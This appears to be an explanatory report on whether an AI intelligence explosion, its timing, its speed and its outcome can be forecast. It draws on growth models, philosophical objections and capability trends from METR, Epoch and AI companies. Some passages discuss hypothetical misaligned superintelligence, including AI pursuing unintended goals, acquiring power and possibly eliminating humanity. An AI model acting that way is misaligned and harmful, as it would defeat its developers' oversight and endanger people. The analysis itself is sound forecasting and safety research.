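# Whether an intelligence explosion and its outcome can be forecast

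## What is being forecast, and what makes a forecast useful

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems, by doing AI research, pack years of advance into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also outdo people at designing machines, and so could build a better one. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, though AI companies now hand a growing part of their research to their own systems, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

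Better AI can come from better software or from more and better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, whose cycles differ considerably in length. AI that improves software can start on its successor after a training run of about three months. AI that designs better chips has to wait many months while factories make them, and AI that builds the factories has to wait years. Most forecasting work concerns the first loop, and in particular a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed.

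The speed worries people mainly because of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train modern systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so nobody can look up what goals a system has. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, the billions of numbers set by training. If capability research sped up tenfold and alignment and interpretability research did not, developers would be running systems far beyond their ability to check. AI systems might also do alignment research wholly or largely by themselves, which is called automated alignment research, but how fast that would go is one of the least known quantities in the subject.

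### Four questions

A forecaster can ask whether an intelligence explosion will happen, when, how fast it will go, and how it will turn out. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered the others.

It can be easier to forecast whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and how it will turn out, than when. With an election, the timing is easier to forecast because the date is set in advance. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which improvements to AI software arrive at random moments, more often as the software gets better. The model's settings make an explosion either certain or impossible, and chance affects only its date, so an observer who knew the settings would know whether an explosion was coming but not exactly when. In a second, simpler model, the same researchers divide an automated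 workforce between capability research and oversight research at a fixed ratio. How well each field responds to extra effort then determines whether oversight pulls ahead of capability or falls too far behind to catch up. Except in one borderline case, changing the ratio changes the dates but not which field ends up ahead.

The usual term for "how fast" is takeoff speed, the time AI takes to go from a stated milestone to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same events can give very different takeoff speeds depending on the milestone. Suppose AI can do all the coding work of a leading AI company in January 2028, does all of AI research in January 2030, and reaches superintelligence in July 2030. Takeoff takes thirty months measured from the first milestone and six months measured from the second.

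Some forecasters would rather drop the terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". Both have had several definitions, and the cut-offs are hard to defend. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, counted a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and it is not obvious why worlds on either side of that line should be treated differently. A reader who hears "slow takeoff" may also assume that governments have recognized the risks or that alignment has turned out to be easier, when neither follows. These forecasters prefer to name two milestones and estimate the time between them. Others reply that whether progress will be smooth or jump suddenly is a real point of dispute, which discussing dates tends to obscure, but forecasters who keep the terms can easily state the milestones too.

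Forecasts of whether an explosion will happen have a similar problem, because researchers define an explosion differently. Davidson and colleagues call the speed that qualifies as one "fairly arbitrary". They would also count a single large increase in the pace of progress when AI replaces human researchers, even if the pace then stayed constant. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, and leave a precise test for future work. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give different probabilities of an explosion.

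### The feedback loop in one equation

Let A stand for software quality. Economists who study innovation often write its growth as dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ. E is research effort, λ measures how much the pace gains from more of it, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A: software that needs half the computing power per automated researcher lets the same chips run twice as many. So E = kA for some constant k, and putting this into the equation gives

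dA/dt = c·A^(1+e), with e = λ − β and c = k^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^e. When e = 0, the rate is constant, so growth is exponential. Each improvement raises the growth rate if e is positive and lowers it if e is negative.

The sign of e depends only on the ratio r = λ/β, because e = β(r − 1). Researchers call r the returns to research, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, fully automated research accelerates. Most central estimates for AI software are somewhat above 1, with wide ranges.

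Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of progress then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. The table shows two runs of the example, plus a fourth doubling and values of r calculated for this report.

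| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed, r ≈ 1.7 | Months taken | Papers needed, r ≈ 0.6 | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.75 | 0.84 | 54 | 6.75 |

Ideas get harder to find in both runs. In the run with r ≈ 1.7, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, but twice as many researchers are writing them, so it takes three quarters of the time. Since the first doubling takes two months, an infinite series of doublings would take 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. In the run with r ≈ 0.6, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so it takes 1.5 times as long even with twice as many researchers. After eight months, the software in that run has doubled twice.

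Nobody in the field seems to take the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares it to singularities in physics, where something the model leaves out must take over before the singularity is reached. The curve may still fit well over a large range of capability before that. Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, even though each doubling would be slower than the one before. A forecaster who correctly predicts that progress will not accelerate could therefore still badly misjudge how much of it occurs in the first year.

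### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast of a date is a probability distribution over the possible dates, including some probability that the event never happens. A single year, such as "2032", is at best a summary of that distribution. A fuller forecast might give a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by 2032, and 80% by 2060, with the remaining 20% for later or never.

A good forecast of this kind is calibrated and sharp. It is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. It is sharp if its distribution is narrow, which makes it more informative.

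Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A colleague who announces 90% on some mornings and 5% on the rest, and sees rain on 90% and 5% of those days, is equally well calibrated and far more useful. Calibration is also a property of many forecasts together. An intelligence explosion may happen once or never, so the evidence that a forecaster is calibrated has to come from other questions.

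*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) provides a real example of low sharpness. Tadepalli ran a model of AI research many times, drawing new values for its uncertain inputs each time, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. That is about as unsharp as an answer to a yes-or-no question can be. It would still give a government that had put the chance at one in a thousand reason to change its plans, but a government that already thought the chance was about even would learn nothing about which future to prepare for.

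### Where the width comes from

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are wide for different reasons, and only some of the width will yield to research.

Chance variation is the spread that remains even when a forecaster knows every parameter exactly. Li and colleagues fix r at 1.386, suppose that each improvement doubles software quality, and set the expected wait for the first one at 4.5 months. Their model then puts the explosion 19 months away on average, with a 90% range of roughly 10 to 32 months. Better data on r cannot narrow that range, because the model already treats r as known. Waiting reduces the error in months, but the error stays the same in proportion to the time left. The spread is smaller when progress comes from many small improvements instead of a few large ones, because the luck mostly averages out.

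Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's fixed quantities, and better data can reduce it. When Li and colleagues let r vary over a range that matches one published estimate, and leave out luck, the chance that r exceeds 1 is 74%. If it does, the median wait for an explosion is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The long tail comes from values of r barely above 1, where progress accelerates so slowly that the explosion is decades away. The average wait is infinite, although every case included ends in an explosion. They offer these figures to illustrate the mathematics, not to forecast AI, and the range for r is open to dispute.

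The model may also be wrong. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of explosive growth curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had plenty of data, but the forecast failed because they assumed population would keep following the curve.

The equation for software quality has similar weak points. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion would involve. Tadepalli objects that the standard version treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Small changes to the equation also make a large difference. Ord replaces the power of A with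 A·log(A) and gets growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Li and colleagues also remove the infinity, by adding a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it. With a three-month delay, growth is still extremely fast, with the logarithm of A doubling about every six months, but the model no longer gives a date when A becomes infinite.

A probability calculated from a model does not include the chance that the model is wrong. The forecaster has to estimate that chance by judgement, and running more simulations will not provide it.

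### Two meanings of "cannot be forecast"

People who say that an intelligence explosion cannot be forecast may mean that no probability is justified, because there are no similar events to count and no model has proved reliable. On this view, 5% and 50% are equally arbitrary. Or they may mean that some probability distributions are justified, but all of them are too wide to guide action. A forecaster would have to answer the first claim by showing what the probabilities are based on, and the second by identifying a decision that the forecast would change.

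Whether a range is too wide therefore depends on who is using it. In the case from Li and colleagues, the 90% range is 10 to 32 months. An investor who needs to name the quarter cannot use this range. But it is sharp enough for a government that needs twelve months to set up a safety programme and wants a 95% chance of having it ready in time, because the early end of the range falls inside those twelve months. Li and colleagues calculate that such a programme has to start while software is still expected to take at least 5.6 months to double, and in this example the expected doubling time is already down to 4.5 months. A government that looked only at the average wait of 19 months would have thought it had time to spare.

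Either claim can also be true of one question and false of another. The growth equation gives a forecaster some basis for estimating whether, when and how fast an intelligence explosion would happen, even if its inputs are shaky, but it has no term for what AI systems are trying to do. Someone could consistently accept a wide probability distribution over dates and hold that nobody has grounds for assigning any probability to how an intelligence explosion would turn out.

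## The case that it cannot be forecast

### Predicting something smarter than yourself

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the best-known reason for thinking that nobody can forecast what follows an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, the world will differ from the human past as radically as people differ from other animals, and the models people use to think about the future will stop working. He thought that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully from real technology had already noticed the problem and felt "an opaque wall across the future".

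Vinge thought the world after greater-than-human intelligence could not be foreseen, but he was willing to forecast when that intelligence would arrive and roughly how fast progress would be. Extrapolating mainly from computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected machines to take over steadily higher-level jobs beforehand, and progress to become much faster afterwards.

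Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to prove the intuition that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He argued that anyone who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof only rules out predicting every decision correctly. A weak chess player can often see that a grandmaster will have to recapture a piece, without being able to play as well as the grandmaster. Yampolskiy accepts this limitation. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and adds that people may still do better than chance. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats both the proof and this concession.

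Forecasters can often predict an outcome without predicting the specific actions that lead to it. The developers of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess better than any person, did not know which move it would play next, but they could predict that it would win. As the gap in skill between two players grows, the stronger player's moves become harder for the weaker player to predict, but the result becomes easier to predict. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score about 99%.

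This reply depends on knowing that the program is trying to win. With a superintelligence, people may disagree about exactly that. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that someone has set a chess program to win and a 30% chance that someone has set it to lose. Then

P(it wins) = 0.7 × P(it wins, if set to win) + 0.3 × P(it wins, if set to lose).

For a very strong program, the first probability on the right is close to 1 and the second is close to 0, so the answer is about 0.7. Making the program even stronger would not help the forecaster, because the only uncertainty left is about its goal. Similarly, a forecaster who is confident that a superintelligence will achieve its goal has learned very little about how an intelligence explosion will turn out.

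In a response to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested looking at the values of the people who will build the first superintelligence. He argued that they probably hold one of a fairly small number of sets of values, and that the world would settle into the state that best fits those values. But this assumes that the builders manage to pass their values on to the superintelligence, so it doesn't help anyone who doubts that they will solve alignment.

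A forecaster can still predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing its goal. Energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so almost any AI has a reason to acquire them, and Yampolskiy himself expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to do so. But whether the outcome is good or bad for people depends largely on the AI's goal.

There is also a limit to how confidently anyone can say what a superintelligence could do. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that people in the twenty-first century can do things that would have looked like magic in the eleventh. It argues that unknown possibilities should raise our estimate of a superintelligence's abilities, because a superintelligence would seek out the useful ones and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky is uneasy about this argument, even though it favours his own view, because he can't see what evidence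 would count against it, and an argument that no evidence could defeat does not depend on what the world is like.

### Predicting what nobody yet knows

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper set out to refute the idea that scholars can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course, though he wasn't writing about AI. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will only come to know later, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. He thought this limit also applied to machines, because no calculating machine could predict its own future results.

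An intelligence explosion would consist almost entirely of new knowledge, so the argument seems to fit it very well. It clearly covers the content of a solution to alignment, since anyone who could write down a method that reliably makes a superintelligence pursue its developers' goals would already have solved the problem. Forecasters therefore have to guess at whatever depends on the method's details, such as how much it will cost to use and whether people will be able to check that it has worked.

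People can still have good reasons for believing something about a discovery before anyone makes it. Mathematicians were confident that Fermat's Last Theorem was true long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, though none of them could have written his proof. An alignment researcher might similarly have good reason to think that a solution will involve interpretability, without knowing how.

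Popper's argument also doesn't rule out predicting the rate of discovery. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades, although nobody knew at the start which inventions would sustain it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky notes that they did so in 2008, several years early. Human-level AI did not arrive then, because it also needed software that nobody yet knew how to write.

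Moravec's forecast shows why a rate may not be enough to give a date. If a problem needs N more discoveries and researchers make v of them a year, the solution takes N/v years. Past research gives some evidence about v, but estimating N requires knowing something about the solution, which Popper's argument does make difficult. Suppose researchers make ten relevant discoveries a year, and a solution to alignment needs somewhere between 3 and 300. The solution would then take between about four months and thirty years. If automated research raised the rate tenfold, the range would run from eleven days to three years, but the longest wait would still be a hundred times the shortest.

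Forecasters of AI capabilities can partly avoid the problem by extrapolating test scores, which measure results directly, but alignment researchers have no agreed measure of how much of alignment is left to solve.

### Trends fitted while people do the research

One weakness of extrapolating test scores is that people did most of the research behind the existing trends, whereas AI would do it in an intelligence explosion.

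In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas described the general mistake of using a trend observed under one policy to predict the effects of another. Economists had found that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a relationship called the Phillips curve, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But they had observed the curve while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation and adjusted to it, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model what produces a trend, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and not just the trend.

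Yudkowsky applies this to computing. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace past the point where a cheap computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the intelligence of the minds designing them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He argued that engineers produce Moore's law, so faster engineers should speed it up. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human engineers, and the engineers then start running on the computers. The first doubling after the switch still takes 18 months, but the next ones take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure, but he does think progress would accelerate.

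A change of this kind can sometimes be forecast. Yudkowsky's example is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The team pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite a few inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. Anyone extrapolating from those results would have expected the count to level off again. Fermi predicted that after the next pull it would keep climbing, because he understood neutrons and had already calculated how many layers of uranium the pile would need. He was right, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. The same knowledge kept the experiment safe, since a pile only slightly more reactive could have doubled its output every tenth of a second.

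Nobody understands AI research well enough to follow Lucas's advice fully. The growth equation for software quality treats research effort as a separate quantity that AI can increase, as he advised, but researchers have to estimate the equation's parameters from the period when people did the work. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he worries most about how the pace of progress depends on research talent and computing power. Nobody knows what happens when there is far more talent than computing power. Progress could "fizzle out completely" for lack of chips, or it could "go vertical".

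A simple example shows why past data may not settle this. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the amount of computing power, both starting at 1. The table gives the pace of progress under three formulas.

| Formula for the pace of progress | Labour and computing power both grow tenfold | Labour alone grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of L and C | 10 | 1 |
| √(L × C) | 10 | about 32 |
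| The average of L and C | 10 | about 500 |

If labour and computing power had always grown at the same rate, all three formulas would fit the past perfectly, yet they would still give completely different answers once AI makes labour abundant. The two have not grown at exactly the same rate, so real data provide some evidence about which formula is right, but nobody has observed an AI company with a thousand times its current research labour and the same chips.

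The example also weakens Yudkowsky's claim about direction. Under the first formula, faster researchers make no difference, because they spend the extra time waiting for computers to run their experiments. Ord identifies a similar unknown, the generation time, which is how long one loop from better AI to better AI research and back takes. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Automating research therefore makes it harder to say whether there will be an explosion, as well as how fast it would be.

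Alexander nevertheless gives probabilities. He puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields follows in less than one year, 50% in less than four, and 75% in less than ten. He is least certain how long after the first milestone AI could achieve a century of technological progress in a year, if someone gave it laboratories and factories to run. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years and a 75% chance that it takes less than fifty, so the middle half of his distribution covers a 25-fold range.

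### Probabilities without a track record

Alexander's critics could fairly ask why anyone should believe those numbers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask a similar question in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology. The essay is about probabilities of human extinction, which some people use to argue for restrictions on AI development. They think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that such a probability is credible.

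One way to forecast an event is to count similar events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, which forecasters call a reference class. No such class exists for extinction caused by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither can be used to estimate how likely developers are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Yudkowsky described the same problem with the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil compared it to Moore's law. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the beginnings of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that would double in size every week to month. Someone else online compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky thinks that when everyone finds a different comparison obvious, the event is probably too unlike all of them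 to be forecast this way.

Another way to estimate a risk is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids, though no modern person has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and governance.

The remaining way to justify a forecast is to point to a record of successful forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate tiny risks without anyone noticing from such a record. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how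 many forecasts it would take for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Under two standard scoring methods, it would take about a hundred million (logarithmic score) or about a trillion (Brier score).

Without a usable record, forecasters disagree widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. Few of them changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading each other. Research on expertise gives a reason to expect this, because forecasters of extinction get no feedback on their predictions. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to agree that experts develop reliable intuition only where events follow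 stable patterns and feedback is quick and clear.

The mathematical objection is much weaker for an intelligence explosion than for extinction, because it concerns probabilities below 1% and Tadepalli's 49% is far above that. Under the Brier score, about 70 questions would give a 95% chance of detecting a forecaster who says 70% whenever the true chance is 50%. It is harder to know whether skill on those questions carries over to an intelligence explosion, but some of them can be closely related to it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to continue to do so. They also agree that a one-off event can have a probability in principle, so the host of the podcast Doom Debates missed their point when he accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian probability.

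Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities are useful even for rare and distant events. They let people see who has been right about AI progress, which vaguer predictions don't, and they can be used alongside scenarios and other methods. These are good reasons to write forecasts down, but they don't show that a government should rely on a probability nobody has been able to check.

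Aryeh Englander made a sharper objection in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. Their essay partly answers this by saying that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify doing so. But that principle is about who carries the burden of proof, not how large the risk is, so it can't support a confident claim that restrictions would increase the risk.

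Another reader objected that the chance of disaster depends on what people do to prevent it, and that doing nothing is hard to define for AI because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Forecasters can deal with this by stating their assumptions. Alexander puts the chance that the first AIs able to overpower humanity would want to eliminate it at 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, and at 20% given what they do now. Stating these conditions makes the meaning of each number clear, but nobody can test either one.

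Narayanan has since made forecasts of his own. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, he expected AI to transform the economy over decades, not months or years. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, he said his general view of AI holds unless something like AI improving itself causes a sudden break. He went further in a comment on a chart that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, showing how much of its research its own AI was doing. He predicted that progress would not suddenly jump even if AI did every task that people can clearly specify, because people would still have to do the work in between. He based this partly on software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies but output has risen only moderately.

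This is a forecast from a small reference class. Narayanan acknowledges that the precedent guarantees nothing but treats it as the default expectation. That is consistent with the 2024 essay, which objected to basing policy on probabilities of extinction but accepted other forecasts about AI. Because he makes this forecast, he can't be counted among those who think nothing useful can be said about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

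### Which arguments rule out a probability

Only two of these arguments deny that a forecaster can give a credible probability, and both are about the outcome of an intelligence explosion. Taken literally, Vinge's wall means that no forecast of the world beyond it deserves any trust. That goes too far, since physics and the usefulness of energy still support some predictions, but his argument is hard to answer where the outcome depends entirely on an AI's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more persuasive, because they ask for evidence and nobody has produced much. Their argument is compatible with better evidence arriving later.

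The arguments from Popper and Lucas only make a forecast less certain. Popper's leaves a forecaster unsure how many discoveries are still needed, and Lucas's adds uncertainty about how quickly automated researchers would make them. Yampolskiy's proof limits forecasting even less, because it rules out only perfect prediction of an AI's actions.

A very wide distribution can still affect a decision. Yudkowsky says of the arrival of advanced AI, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!", but adds that this ignorance still corresponds to some probability distribution over decades. Suppose someone knows only that takeoff will last between one week and a hundred years, and treats every tenfold range within those limits as equally likely. There is then about a 26% chance that it lasts between four months and three years. By this estimate, a safety plan that works only if takeoff lasts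 between four months and three years would probably fail.

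## The case that trends make it foreseeable

### Hanson's outside view

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about intelligence explosions on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles every week to month. He took the outside view, which treats a new event as the next case in a series of past ones. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years or so after the industrial revolution. His forecast assumes another jump of similar size.

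Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to redesign itself would break the trend. Hanson answered that plausible mechanisms are easy to invent, so theorists should test them on familiar cases, where data are plentiful, before trusting them on unfamiliar ones.

Hanson's series contains only two jumps, so it can't support a precise forecast. Today's trend forecasters also prefer measured quantities, but they measure AI directly and get new readings several times a year.

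### Two public trends

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the most widely used measures, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Each estimate is imprecise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to over twenty. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

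The measured trend also depends heavily on the starting year. In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Month-long tasks (167 working hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 working hours) |
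|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Later estimates have mostly been close to the middle row. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success.

METR can no longer follow the trend closely. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had worried about this in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), because longer tasks cost far more to build and METR has to pay skilled people to do them first. He feared that nobody would then know whether horizons were growing steadily or shooting upwards.

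The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on dozens of tests into one number. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

Kokotajlo suspected the faster pace was temporary. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, and they couldn't keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it took up most of the training budget. In December 2025 he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The ECI shows no sign of a slowdown so far, since it rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

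It isn't clear whether progress has accelerated further. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares Epoch's index with Anthropic's own version of it. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and more tasks that a model does on its own. Those skills matter more for automating AI research, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures.

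### What the companies measure

AI companies also track how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

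These figures come from the companies that sell the systems, and each company chose its own definition. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

The share of research work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The share could therefore rise steadily while most of the speed-up came at the end.

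Estimates of how much AI speeds up work vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reviews several. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. People may be poor judges of their own gains, since a 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

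*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes the best outside evidence for a large effect, a METR report on Anthropic. METR found that faster growth in training compute could not explain an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But the report relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's own version of the capability index.

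### From a trend to a takeoff forecast

To turn these trends into a takeoff forecast, a forecaster first extrapolates them to the date of some milestone, such as AI that can do all of AI research, then estimates how much faster research would go at that point. After that, the pace depends on whether each software improvement brings the next one sooner, which it does if r is above 1. The forecaster can then calculate the time to superintelligence, and repeat the calculation thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

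Past data give an estimate of r. In the growth equation for software quality, the growth rate of A is A^(−β)·E^λ. If that rate has stayed roughly constant while research effort E grew, the two factors must have cancelled out. So, writing g for a growth rate,

β·g_A = λ·g_E, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_E.

If software quality tripled each year while research effort also tripled, r would be 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison for Forethought, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software quality had probably grown faster than effort, so r was probably above 1. They also argued that soon after AI could replace researchers, companies would have enough chips to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then speed up suddenly and keep accelerating. The two main obstacles they saw were a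 limited supply of chips for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. But they expected that better software would let both experiments and training use less computing power, as it has in the past.

Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into probabilities in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They ran a simulation with three main uncertain inputs: the initial jump in speed, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Both estimates are conditional on AI having already automated AI research, so they don't depend on when that happens.

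Like Tadepalli, Ord points out that such models account for more researchers but not smarter ones. He suggests the result may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter.

### The AI Futures Model

Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues try to include the quality of AI researchers in the AI Futures Model, which divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The forecasters extend METR's trend until it reaches an automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. They adjust the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. They think doublings must eventually get easier, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time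 horizon.

The date depends heavily on these choices. Keeping Kokotajlo's other settings but assuming a plain exponential trend would move the forecast for the automated coder back five years, to 2034. He also doesn't know what time horizon an automated coder needs. It could be a month or a hundred years at 80% success.

In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments its AI can write. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all of AI research.

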